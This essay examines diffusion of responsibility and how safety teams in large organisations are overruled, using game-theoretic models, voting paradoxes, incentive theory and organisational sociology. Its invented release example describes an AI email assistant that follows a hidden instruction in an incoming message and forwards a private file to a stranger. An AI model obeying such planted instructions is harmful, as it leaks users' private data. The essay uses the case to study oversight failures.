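# Diffusion of responsibility and the overruling of safety teams in large organisations

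## What diffusion of responsibility means, and the ways a safety team is overruled

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when others could act too. Psychologists studied it in the 1960s to explain why witnesses to an emergency may fail to call for help. The idea also applies to large companies, which split dangerous decisions among engineers, reviewers, managers, committees and directors. Each of them can reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with the danger.

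Many companies employ a safety team, whose job is to find, report or reduce the harm a product may do, rather than to build or sell the product. Examples include crash-test engineers at a carmaker and researchers at an AI company who test a new model for dangerous abilities before its release. Such a team can do its work well, give a clear warning and still be overruled. Overruling here means a decision to go ahead despite a safety concern, whatever form that decision takes.

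### Responsibility, blame and accountability

"Responsibility" can mean a duty or a judgement. Before a voyage, a captain is responsible for the safety of the ship, meaning that the captain has a duty. After a wreck, people hold the captain responsible, meaning that they judge and perhaps blame the captain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls the duty prospective responsibility and the judgement retrospective responsibility. The two are usually linked because a captain who had taken the duty more seriously might have averted the wreck.

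Someone can be liable for harm without deserving blame, as a customer might be after slipping and breaking a vase in a shop. People also disagree about what the duty was. If a reviewer thinks her job was to report a fault, and her manager thinks it was to stop the launch, they will disagree afterwards about which of them failed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that it is wrong to hold people fully responsible when their duties were unrealistic from the start. Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering, made a similar complaint in the Los Angeles Times' *Reassessment of Role*, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986: "Engineers have no real opportunity to be responsible if they aren't given authority."

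A person is accountable when they have to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. In the standard analysis, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens calls the person explaining the "actor" and the listener the "forum". The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, whether or not any follow; without that possibility, the actor is merely supplying information. A company that publishes a safety report is therefore transparent but not yet accountable to anyone, because no particular reader has the job of questioning it.

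Accountability in this sense comes after the fact. It can still help beforehand, since people who expect hard questions tend to adjust their plans, and some forums demand the explanation early. Bovens mentions ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary commission before a European council meeting, and who may have to change it if they fail to convince the commission.

Within one company, the person who feels a duty to act, the person who is accountable and the person who is blamed may all be different. An engineer may feel a strong duty to act on a fault but find nobody who will listen, while an executive who answers to a board every quarter may feel no duty about it. Diffusion of responsibility concerns people's sense of duty before something goes wrong. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone answerable for an outcome to which many people each contributed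 a little, and it mostly appears afterwards.

Philosophers disagree about whether a company itself can be blamed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains. Sceptics such as R. S. Downie hold that blame requires a faulty moral choice and that only individuals make such choices. Defenders such as Peter French reply that some descriptions fit only groups, since a single player cannot have "lost the football game" in the sense that a team can. "Released the product" seems to be such a description, because no one employee did it. A forward-looking version of collective responsibility avoids much of this dispute because it concerns who should repair the harm and prevent the next one. That is often the more useful question about a company, but answering it does not identify who made the decision.

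### One release decision, from the engineer to the board

In an invented example, a company is about to release an AI assistant that reads a customer's email and acts on it. Three weeks before launch, an engineer sees the assistant forward a private file to a stranger because an incoming message contained a hidden instruction to do so. She repeats the test fifty times and gets the same result twice.

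At this point, the problem may never be reported. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) gives three reasons why a witness among other witnesses may do nothing: the duty to help is spread over everyone present, so is any blame for not helping, and somebody out of sight may already be acting. The engineer may likewise assume that one of the forty colleagues using the same test build has already filed a report, and that the problem isn't her job because she works on the calendar feature. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) argues that once an organisation breaks work into routine pieces, people attend to the efficiency of their own piece and stop asking whether the whole is moral. Bandura was writing about executions, massacres and arms dealing, so a software launch is a distant analogy, but the division of labour is similar.

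Suppose she does report it. A safety reviewer reproduces the fault and considers it serious. Two failures in fifty is 4 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so he asks for two more weeks of testing to narrow the range. He can recommend a delay but can't order one. His warning can lose force here because "we don't know yet" is an honest finding but an unpersuasive argument for delaying a launch.

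The product manager then condenses the reviewer's six pages into a line for the release committee: "Known issue, about 4 per cent in testing, fix in progress." The line is accurate, but it omits the range and the request for two weeks. *Ethical challenges in a technological environment* (1999), a commentary on the philosopher Michael Davis's account of how engineers and managers fail to communicate, describes how crucial information then gets stuck somewhere in the organisation and nobody can weigh the arguments carefully.

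The committee has nine members and an hour for a dozen items. The lawyer has read the terms of service. The security specialist has checked how the product stores data and is satisfied, so the minutes record "security: approved", which a later reader will take to cover the hidden instructions as well. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, an opinion column in the legal magazine Slaw, reports much the same from managers and lawyers in many sectors. Asked who is responsible for the risks of AI, they answer "We have a committee" or "IT says it's fine". The column argues that committees deliberate and recommend but seldom own a risk, and that a technical department can vouch only for technical matters. The evidence is anecdotal, gathered in conversation, but the column identifies the problem at this step, which is that nobody owns the risk.

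A chief executive who has the authority to stop any launch sees a slide that reads "review complete, no blockers" and approves the launch, unaware that there was a choice to make because nobody told her. The omission may be innocent, but it may also suit her, since Bandura observed that people in authority often keep themselves uninformed by not asking obvious questions.

The board hears about the assistant at its next quarterly meeting, after the customers' files have gone. Its members can still question the chief executive and even dismiss her, which makes the board a forum in Bovens's sense, but they are too late to protect the files.

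### Decision rights and vetoes

Much of what happened in that story depended on the reviewer having only a right to advise, with no decision right or veto. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision, such as stopping a test or approving a release. A veto is a decision right to stop something, and others cannot simply set it aside. Job titles are a poor guide to who has these rights. A "head of safety" has only a right to advise if the chief executive can cancel their objection by email. A junior inspector may have a veto if the law requires their signature.

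Fama and Jensen (1983) studied organisations in which the people who make decisions do not bear most of the risk, including large corporations, professional partnerships and nonprofits. They found that contracts in these organisations commonly separate proposing and carrying out a decision from approving it and monitoring the results. The invented company formally had this separation, but the product manager both proposed the launch and wrote the summary on which the approval rested. Safety risks add a further difficulty, because the shareholders who bear a corporation's financial risk elect its board, whereas a customer whose file leaks usually has no vote.

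### Four ways to overrule a safety team

The simplest way to overrule a safety team is to reject its concern. Someone with the authority to decide hears the warning, disagrees and goes ahead. For example, the chief executive reads all six pages of the team's warning, judges the risk acceptable and launches on Tuesday. This at least tends to leave a record and a person who can explain the decision.

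A manager can also bypass the team, so that its concern is never raised when it could still stop anything. For example, a product manager might rename a launch a "limited preview" because previews do not need a safety review. Afterwards, the missing review is much harder to notice than a rejected warning would have been.

Starving a safety team of time or resources is an even less visible way to overrule it. A reviewer might ask for two weeks and get three days. He may well sign the form because he found nothing new in that time, and his signature then counts as consent. No one ever has to disagree with him. The person who caused the shortage may not even work on the product, since a budget decision made a year earlier can have the same effect.

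Finally, management can change the rule behind the concern. For example, company policy might forbid a release when more than 1 per cent of tests fail, but a week before launch the committee raises the limit to 5 per cent, and the product now complies. Such a change can be legitimate, since rules do need revising and the old limit may have been arbitrary. The best way to judge it is usually to look at the timing and ask whether anyone would have proposed the change if the product had passed.

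### When nobody decides, and when somebody does

Overruling and diffusion can lead to the same launch and the same harm, but in overruling somebody makes a decision, with at least some idea that there is an objection, whereas in diffusion nobody decides. Darley and Latané had the impression that the people in their experiment who failed to help were still undecided when the time ran out.

The two problems also need different remedies. The Slaw column recommends naming an owner for the risk, which helps against diffusion. It does much less against overruling, because the owner may be the executive who wants to launch. In that case the safety team needs a veto, or the owner needs to face a forum whose members will ask awkward questions. A company that treats the wrong problem may see no improvement.

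Diffusion of responsibility and the overruling of a safety team often occur together. Suppose a product manager cuts safety testing to a weekend. The reviewer signs for what he was able to test, the committee relies on his signature, and the chief executive relies on the committee. After a leak, an investigator asks each of them who decided to accept the risk. The reviewer points to the short deadline, the product manager to the reviewer's signature, and the chief executive to the committee's minutes. Their answers are all true, but the product manager overruled the safety team by leaving it too little time to test, and the process made that decision look like everyone's. Bandura used the phrase "foggy nonresponsibility" for what investigators find in such cases instead of clear evidence of who was responsible. Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" describes a related arrangement in which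 a rule or committee makes the decision and nobody can change it or answer for it.

A review process can therefore protect the person who overrules a safety concern, and a more elaborate process protects them better. The process can still help, since without the committee the engineer's report might have gone nowhere. But we learn very little from the fact that a review took place unless we also know what the reviewers saw and whether any of them could have said no.

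### When overruling is legitimate

Executives can have good reasons to overrule a safety team. They have to weigh safety against other goods, some of which also affect people's welfare. For example, a delayed medical product leaves patients untreated, and a company that never ships cannot pay for a safety team. Safety staff can also be wrong about the facts, and they are biased towards caution because people will ask them about the harm they missed but rarely about the benefit they delayed.

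Overruling a safety team can be reasonable. Suppose a fault has a 5 per cent chance of causing $40 million of harm, and a delay costing $3 million would remove the risk entirely. The expected harm is $2 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so an executive who overrules the team and launches has made no mistake, even if the harm then occurs. But suppose the full harm is $100 million, of which the company would bear only $40 million and its customers the rest. The expected harm is now $5 million, so the delay is worth its cost, but the company would still expect to lose less by launching. An executive who counts only the company's losses would therefore make the wrong decision in the second case, and an outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell which case it was.

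The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the US published an ethics opinion on a dispute in which engineers at one company believed that machinery designed by engineers at another would endanger the public. The NSPE suggested that an impartial body of experts examine the question if the disagreement is honest. It added that the worried engineers should refuse to take part in production for as long as they hold their view. This approach is sensible because it lets engineers act on their concerns without assuming that they are correct.

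An overruled warning is not in itself proof of a fault. It matters more whether the person who overruled it had the authority to do so and had read the warning in close to its author's own words. A written reason also helps, because without one, anyone reviewing the decision later has little to question.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how often responsibility is diffused or safety teams are overruled, and why, but each has limits. Formal models can prove that careful people may together produce a careless decision, but not how common that is. Sociologists who study organisations closely can trace how a warning fades, but only in a handful of places. Experiments with people or AI agents can isolate a cause, though in settings much simpler than a company. Accident inquiries obtain documents that nobody else sees, but they examine launches that ended badly and hardly ever similar ones that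 did not. Statistics across firms include the uneventful cases, but it is hard to separate cause from coincidence in them. The record at AI companies relies on people who left and on what the companies chose to publish. Written rules show who has the formal authority to say no, but not whether anyone has used it.

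## Formal models: how careful people produce a careless decision

A formal model reduces a situation to a few people, their choices and what each choice is worth to them, in order to work out what sensible people would do. The people in the models below weigh the drawbacks of their choices correctly and vote honestly, but a bad product can still be released. Researchers have tested one of these models thoroughly in laboratories.

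### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit everyone, and links it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had studied in emergencies. N people see the same problem. If at least one of them acts, everyone gains b, but each person who acts loses c, which is less than b. They all choose at the same time, without talking. In a company, acting might mean filing a fault report. Then c is a lost afternoon and an irritated manager, and b is whatever each employee personally gains if the fault never ships.

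Each person would act if they knew that nobody else would, because b − c is better than nothing, but would leave it to a colleague if they knew the colleague would act. There are therefore N stable arrangements in which exactly one person acts, but people who cannot talk have no way to pick one. Since they are all in the same position, game theorists look for the symmetric Nash equilibrium, a single probability of acting that gives nobody a reason to change if everyone uses it.

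Let q be the probability that any one person does nothing. A person who acts gets b − c for certain. A person who does nothing gets b unless the other N − 1 people also do nothing, which has probability q^(N−1). People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good, so:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Each person therefore acts with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that nobody acts is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

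Suppose the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit, so that c/b is 0.25. In a pair, each person acts with probability 0.75, and the chance that nobody acts is 0.06. With five people, each acts with probability 0.29, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 0.18. With twenty, the figures are 0.07 and 0.23. Adding witnesses makes the group less reliable because each person becomes less likely to act. If five people each still acted with probability 0.75, the chance that nobody acts would be only about 0.001.

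A person is pivotal when their choice changes the outcome, which in this game happens only if nobody else acts. By the equation above, the chance of that is c/b, or 0.25 here, however large the group is. If the chance were higher, acting would be worthwhile and people would act more often. The chance that the whole group stays silent is 0.25 multiplied by the chance that the remaining person also does nothing, so it rises towards 0.25 as the group grows but never passes it.

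Under that ceiling, if c is only 1 per cent of b, the probability that nobody reports is at most 0.01. But b is the reporter's own gain, and most of the benefit of a safe product goes to customers, so b can be small even when the danger is grave. An employee who expects to lose a promotion for reporting may have a c larger than b, and would then stay silent even as the only witness. Diffusion of responsibility does not cause that silence, and telling staff that "safety is everyone's job" will not fix it.

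*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that the chance of nobody acting rises with the number of people, even if a manager avoids duplicated effort by asking for volunteers anonymously and picking just one to do the work. Naming one person in advance works better in theory because it selects one of the N stable arrangements. Researchers have tried a version of this with a designated safety lead in teams of AI agents.

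### What people do when they play the game

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had paid participants play the game in groups of 2 to 12, with a constant cost ratio of 0.25. Individuals acted less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. But it became less common for nobody to act as groups grew, although the equilibrium predicts that it would become more common.

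Their explanation is that people make mistakes. In a "quantal response" model, players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, especially when the two are almost equally good. Mistakes move everyone's rate of acting towards one half. This lowers the rate in a pair, where the equilibrium is 75 per cent, and raises it in a group of twelve, where the equilibrium is only 12 per cent. With twelve people, even a small rise makes it much more likely that somebody acts. *Application*, a chapter of an online guide to estimating such models, refitted the quantal response model to the experiment's data. The table compares the fitted rates of acting, and the implied chance that nobody acts, with Diekmann's equilibrium.

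| Group size | Each acts, equilibrium | Nobody acts, equilibrium | Each acts, fitted | Nobody acts, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 22% | 20% | 7% |

Players in that experiment had twenty rounds to learn. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play only once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10 and acting cost either €5 or €8. In equilibrium, only about 21 per cent of groups of 15 would have a volunteer at the higher cost. All six such groups had one, and so did every larger group, although there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. The groups that failed were the small ones, and at the higher cost only 41 per cent of groups of three had a volunteer. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* likewise argues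 that there is no empirical support for the predicted fall in the chance of getting at least one volunteer as groups grow.

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) ran the test most like a workplace, reported in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*. They hired more than 2,000 people on an online labour market to check user comments for hate speech, then asked each to do a second batch for the team. If anyone in the team agreed, every member got €0.90. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers who expected a colleague to volunteer were more likely to do so themselves, the opposite of what free-riders would do. Team size mattered only in an additional experiment, in which the researchers made clear that the extra work served no purpose beyond the bonus.

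Diekmann's prediction that everyone is more likely to stay silent in a crowd than in a pair has done badly in tests, though it is the part of his result that should worry a company most. People who care about the work seem to calculate less than the model requires. Still, reporting a fault three weeks before a launch may offend many people, which rating comments does not.

The experiments also differ from a company because everyone in them knows there is a problem and how many others know. A large group is safer only if many of its members have seen the danger. Suppose only three of forty-one staff notice a fault, but each assumes that all the others have seen it too. If each of the three has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, roughly the rate at which Kopányi-Peuker saw people act in her largest groups, the chance that none of them does is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent.

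Colleagues also deal with each other repeatedly, which ought to help. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) analyses an indefinitely repeated version of the game in which volunteers split the cost. Efficient volunteering can last if people care enough about the future and any lapse would end cooperation for good. That threat depends on people noticing the lapse, but when a fault goes unreported, there is usually no record of who saw it.

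### Approval gates

Most companies supplement volunteers with a series of gates, each with a reviewer who decides whether a product may proceed. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) treated an organisation as an arrangement of judges who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and asked how the arrangement combines their errors. A project needs every judge's approval in what they call a "hierarchy", but only one judge's in a "polyarchy".

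Suppose three reviewers work independently, and any of them can veto a product. If each wrongly passes 20 per cent of bad products, together they let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If each is less careful because the other two are checking, and passes 60 per cent, together they let through 21.6 per cent, which is more than the 20 per cent that one careful reviewer would let through alone.

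A reviewer can have good reason to check less carefully when others are checking too. Suppose one product in ten is bad, each reviewer loses 100 points of reputation if a bad one gets out, and a careful check takes 2 points more effort than a quick one. For a lone reviewer, care cuts the chance of passing a bad product from 60 to 20 per cent. This reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 0.4 × 100, or 4 points, which is more than the extra effort. If the reviewer has two colleagues who check quickly, a careful check can change the outcome only when both of them pass the bad product, which happens 36 per cent of the time. Care then reduces the expected loss by only 1.44 points, which is less than the extra effort. If the colleagues are careful, the reduction is even smaller. Given what each stands to lose, all three therefore do best to check quickly.

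However, this result depends on how much each reviewer has at stake. If each loses 200 points for a bad release, it is worthwhile for one of the three to be careful while the others coast, and 7.2 per cent of bad products get through, far fewer than with a single careful reviewer. Adding reviewers backfires only when each has enough at stake to be careful alone but too little to be careful when others are also checking.

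A problem that is harder to fix is that gates are rarely independent. Suppose 10 per cent of bad products have a fault that the company's standard test cannot detect, and all three reviewers rely on that test, so they pass every one of those products. Each reviewer could still have an overall error rate of 20 per cent, but the three gates together would let through about 10 per cent of bad products instead of 0.8 per cent. Auditing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

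All this assumes that a reviewer's "no" stops the product. If reviewers can only advise, whoever receives their advice decides how many objections are enough to stop the product. The table shows the results for three careful, independent reviewers, assuming that each wrongly objects to 10 per cent of good products.

| What it takes to launch | Bad products released | Good products blocked |
|---|---|---|
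| Approval from all three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Approval from any two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Approval from any one | 48.8% | 0.1% |

An executive who can shop around for a single "yes" has turned the hierarchy into a polyarchy without changing the organisation chart. Adding a fourth reviewer then raises the share of bad products released from 49 to 59 per cent, because one more person might approve them. If every reviewer had a veto, adding the fourth would cut that share from 0.8 to 0.16 per cent. If the executive launches regardless of what the reviewers say, their skill makes no difference.

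Executives may want gates that only advise because, as the right-hand column shows, three vetoes block more than a quarter of good products, some of which would have helped people. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given the cost of each kind of error and of reviewing. No rule is best in every case, but a veto is easiest to justify when a bad release does much more harm than a delay.

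### Paying for what can be measured

How carefully a reviewer or an engineer works also depends on what the company rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who cannot observe effort directly and a worker with several tasks. In this setting, a bonus affects which tasks the worker attends to as well as how hard the worker tries. In their leading example, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, so the teachers spend more of their limited attention on the basic skills that the tests cover and less on curiosity or writing, which nobody measures.

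Suppose an engineer builds features and looks for dangers, and a manager can count only the features. If we ignore the engineer's dislike of risk, the best bonus for each unit of feature work is B₁ − B₂ × d, where B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of feature work, B₂ is the value of an extra unit of safety work, and d is the amount of safety work that each extra unit of feature work displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and d is one half, the best bonus is 6, so the employer should pay less than the feature work is worth. If B₂ is 30 instead, the formula gives −5, and any bonus for features does more harm than good.

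The result is more extreme if an hour on one task is an hour lost to the other. Any bonus for features, however small, makes every hour on features more rewarding to the engineer than an hour on safety, so safety gets no time. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This works because people in their model will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

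Safety is especially hard to measure because success means that nothing goes wrong. Suppose a neglected product has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year and a well-tended one has a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, 82 per cent of the neglected products will have a clean record, against 90 per cent of the others. A manager who looked at one product's record would learn almost nothing about the team behind it, and most bonuses are awarded well before ten years have passed. Companies can count tests run or reports closed instead, but staff can raise those numbers without making the product safer, just as teachers can raise test scores without teaching better. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to improve her rating.

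The model implies two remedies. The employer can weaken the reward for the competing task, for example by cutting launch bonuses, which encourages safety work without anyone measuring it. Or the employer can divide the tasks between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that only one person should be responsible for each task, and that one worker should do the easily measured tasks, with much stronger incentives than the worker who does the rest. This is a reasonable argument for a separate safety team on fixed salaries.

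But the two workers in the model do not interfere with each other's work. In a company, the product team's bonus may depend on a launch that the safety team wants to delay, so strong incentives for the product team create production pressure on the safety team. Separating the jobs protects the safety team's attention but does not shield its decisions from that pressure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from sales and fast food. Electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and managers of company-owned burger restaurants typically had no explicit bonus, while franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales. These patterns fit the theory, but neither setting closely resembles a safety team.

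### When a committee believes something that most of its members do not

Even a committee whose members all study the evidence carefully can reach a conclusion that most of them reject. Suppose that a product is safe only if its tests are sound and its safeguards work. Three members judge both claims:

| | Tests are sound | Safeguards work | Product is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | No | No |
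| Member B | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes claim by claim, both claims pass two to one, and together they imply that the product is safe. If it votes directly on whether the product is safe, the answer is no, also by two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) points out that the ideal of deliberation does not settle which procedure a group should follow once it has debated a question properly.

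Larger committees can do even worse. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells Pettit's example of three employees considering whether to give up some pay for a workplace safety measure. A majority accepts each criterion for doing so, yet all three reject the measure. The same could happen in a release committee with nine members and a nine-item checklist. If each member doubts a different item, every item passes eight to one, although no member thinks the product is safe.

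If three members judge two claims independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of accepting any one claim, the pattern in the table occurs about 10 per cent of the time. The problem is not limited to majority voting. List and Pettit (2004) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the dilemma illustrates a general impossibility result, which they had proved two years earlier. Roughly, no procedure can at once treat all members alike, settle every claim by the same rule from the votes on that claim alone, and guarantee consistent answers whatever the members believe.

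We cannot tell from the dilemma alone which answer is correct. If B and C understand the safeguards better than A does, they are right to outvote A, and claim-by-claim voting makes good use of what each member knows. But it can also hide how much doubt there is. The minutes would record two approved claims, yet after an accident A and B could each truthfully say they had never thought the product was safe. A simple precaution is to take the overall vote as well and, if the two results conflict, to find out why before launching.

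### One person's authority

Many people would try to solve all this by putting one person in charge. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved something close to the claim that nothing else works. They count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if two or more people are responsible for the same outcome in this sense. The definition depends on who had the power to act, not on how strongly anyone felt a duty.

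Naumov and Tao's main theorem concerns decisions that people make in turn, each knowing what the others have done so far. If such a procedure never diffuses responsibility, it must always reach a point at which one person can choose freely among all possible outcomes. They call this an "elected dictatorship". With only two people, one of them must have that power from the start, but with three, who gets it can depend on the case. For example, a coordinator might send each launch to either the head of product or the head of safety, whose decision is then final.

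Giving one party the power to decide alone is necessary but not sufficient to prevent diffusion of responsibility. Congress can decide whether a bill becomes law, because it can override the president's veto. Yet if the president vetoes a bill and Congress lets the veto stand, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since either could have made it law. A company in which a committee can override the safety team has the same structure. If a party is responsible only for outcomes it could have prevented, the safety team bears no responsibility for a launch it approves, because the committee could have gone ahead without it.

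Removing diffusion in this formal sense can also make a company less safe. If three reviewers each hold a veto and a bad product gets out, responsibility is diffused because any of them could have stopped it. Giving the only veto to one reviewer would remove this diffusion, but one careful reviewer lets through 20 per cent of bad products, while three careful, independent reviewers let through 0.8 per cent. A company may reasonably accept some argument about who was to blame in exchange for fewer accidents.

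The theorem does not cover simultaneous votes. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot can avoid both diffusion and a dictator, because no single member can be sure of preventing the result when everyone votes at the same moment. However, this also means that nobody is responsible for the result.

A more important assumption is that everyone knows what has happened so far. The chief executive who saw "review complete, no blockers" had the power to stop the launch, so she is responsible under the definition, but she did not know of any reason to stop it. The other models also treat as fixed what a person loses by filing a report, how many gates there are and what earns a bonus. In a real company, executives set most of these terms, sometimes the same executives who want the launch, and a middle manager writes the summary they read.

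## Organisational sociology: how large organisations come to have nobody who answers

Unlike the people in a formal model, employees of a large company often don't know what they are choosing between. They may not know that a colleague left a warning out of a summary, or that a limit they rely on was once a guess. Sociologists and political theorists have tried to explain how this happens, mostly by studying a few organisations closely. They disagree about how much of it is intentional.

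### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to tell who is responsible for it. People usually blame whoever is at the top or blame everyone. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means, and that it is better to ask what each person caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

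Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) argues that this approach works more often than people assume, if we stop accepting some familiar excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organisation, where staff are replaceable. But if it excuses one employee, it also excuses each possible replacement, leaving nobody responsible.

Suppose two directors both approve a launch when one approval would have been enough. Neither director alone could have prevented the launch, so neither is responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition. Thompson counts both as causes, because each approval would have been necessary without the other.

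Ignorance is also a limited excuse. Thompson argues that executives are responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. The chief executive who read "review complete, no blockers" is therefore not clearly innocent, since she could have guessed that a tight deadline might make the summary unreliable. Officials who say they "had no choice" usually mean that all their options were unpleasant, so we should judge their decisions against the options they had.

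Even after all this, the blame may add up to less than the harm. An oil rig explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. The workers did not know who was in charge of the rig at the time. A national commission found a series of identifiable mistakes at three companies. Many of these mistakes had saved time and money, and each looks small beside the damage.

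Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would look for defects in its structure and correct them or recommend changes, and they could be blamed if they neglected a defect. One such defect was that the US agency regulating offshore drilling also had the job of promoting it, and the government split the agency only after the spill. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, which is difficult because the people who know it best tend to be close to those they would oversee. Thompson admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but the people added have narrower duties.

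Mark Bovens developed Thompson's idea in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). He compared four ways to assign blame: to the organisation as if it were a person, to whoever leads it, to all its members equally, or to each member for their own part. After the leak of customers' files, a regulator might fine the company, or the board might dismiss the chief executive, cancel everyone's bonus, or examine what the reviewer and the product manager each did. Bovens saw most promise in judging each person separately, but thought this fair only if employees have some protection when they refuse an order or take a concern outside the organisation.

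### Credit moves up and details move down

While Thompson and Bovens were concerned with how blame ought to be assigned, the sociologist Robert Jackall studied how managers expect it to be assigned. He interviewed managers at several large American companies in the early 1980s. His book *Moral Mazes* (1988) describes a hierarchy in which each manager depends heavily on the approval of the person above. One former executive told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you".

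In a large organisation, a concern can end up with nobody responsible for it even though nobody rejected it. A senior manager sets a broad target and leaves subordinates to work out how to meet it. A subordinate who comes back with a problem looks unable to cope, so subordinates tend not to report bad news. The senior manager gets the credit if the target is met, but may prefer not to hear about problems because knowing the details would mean sharing the blame.

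Managers also change jobs before the consequences arrive. Someone who puts off maintenance can show a better profit this year and win a promotion, and the equipment then fails under a successor. If a neglected fault has a 20 per cent chance of causing a failure each year, a manager who moves on after two years has a 64 per cent chance of leaving before it does. The managers Jackall studied talked about outrunning their mistakes, and he found that their companies made little effort to trace a failure to whoever had caused it. At a chemical company, managers had put off a major repair to a row of coke ovens, and the eventual failure cost far more than the repair would have.

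Jackall also described a health specialist at a textile company who had evidence that noise in the mills was damaging workers' hearing. Other managers found the specialist's moral urgency naive and uncomfortable, since nobody with power wanted to pay for a solution. The safety concern was overruled, though it would be hard to identify when anyone made that decision.

Jackall studied only a handful of companies, so he could not tell how common the pattern he described was. His account should apply less to companies where managers stay for decades, or where the board can reclaim a bonus after a failure. But it suggests a simple check for any company, which is whether anyone looks up who made a past decision even if that person has since moved on.

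### A safety office kept for appearances

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered another reason why a concern may lead to no action. Organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them to. Having the expected departments and policies makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract money and support, whether or not those structures improve its work. When the formal structure gets in the way of the work, managers can decouple the two, leaving a policy in place while daily work goes on without it.

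An AI company might open a safety office because customers and regulators expect one. If the office then recommends delaying a profitable launch, following its advice would reduce revenue, but closing the office would alarm customers. Managers therefore keep the office and don't look closely at whether product teams follow its recommendations. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations avoid checking because checks would expose the gap between official policy and what staff do, and that colleagues instead assume everyone is acting in good faith.

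An engineer who reports a fault to an advisory safety office will probably feel that she has done her duty. The office records the report and advises the product team, which is free to ignore the advice. She might have done more good without the office, because she would have had to argue with the product manager herself.

Meyer and Rowan's paper is mainly theoretical, but later research found decoupling in large companies. Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied American corporations that announced plans to buy back their own shares, which investors tend to welcome, and found that many did not carry them out. This was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board. Share purchases are much easier to check than safety work, so a company could probably leave a safety policy unimplemented for longer without being caught.

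A safety office may be weak because it is new and inexperienced, not because it is there for show. Even staff hired for appearances may take the job seriously and gain influence. If managers resist any attempt to count how often the office has changed a decision, that is a better sign than weakness that the office is there for show.

### How a warning becomes normal

A company can also stop recognising a danger while its engineers are conscientiously examining it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years of decisions that preceded NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger over engineers' objections. Three concepts from that book are now common in safety research.

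Structural secrecy means that division of labour and hierarchy keep decision-makers from learning of a danger, without anyone hiding it. Specialists know their own part and rely on others for the rest. Each level of management receives a shorter summary than the level below it, and outside inspectors depend on the organisation for most of their information. Sending more documents up the hierarchy does not necessarily help, because busy people read less of each one. The release committee in the invented company had only five minutes for each item, so it might not have read the reviewer's full report anyway.

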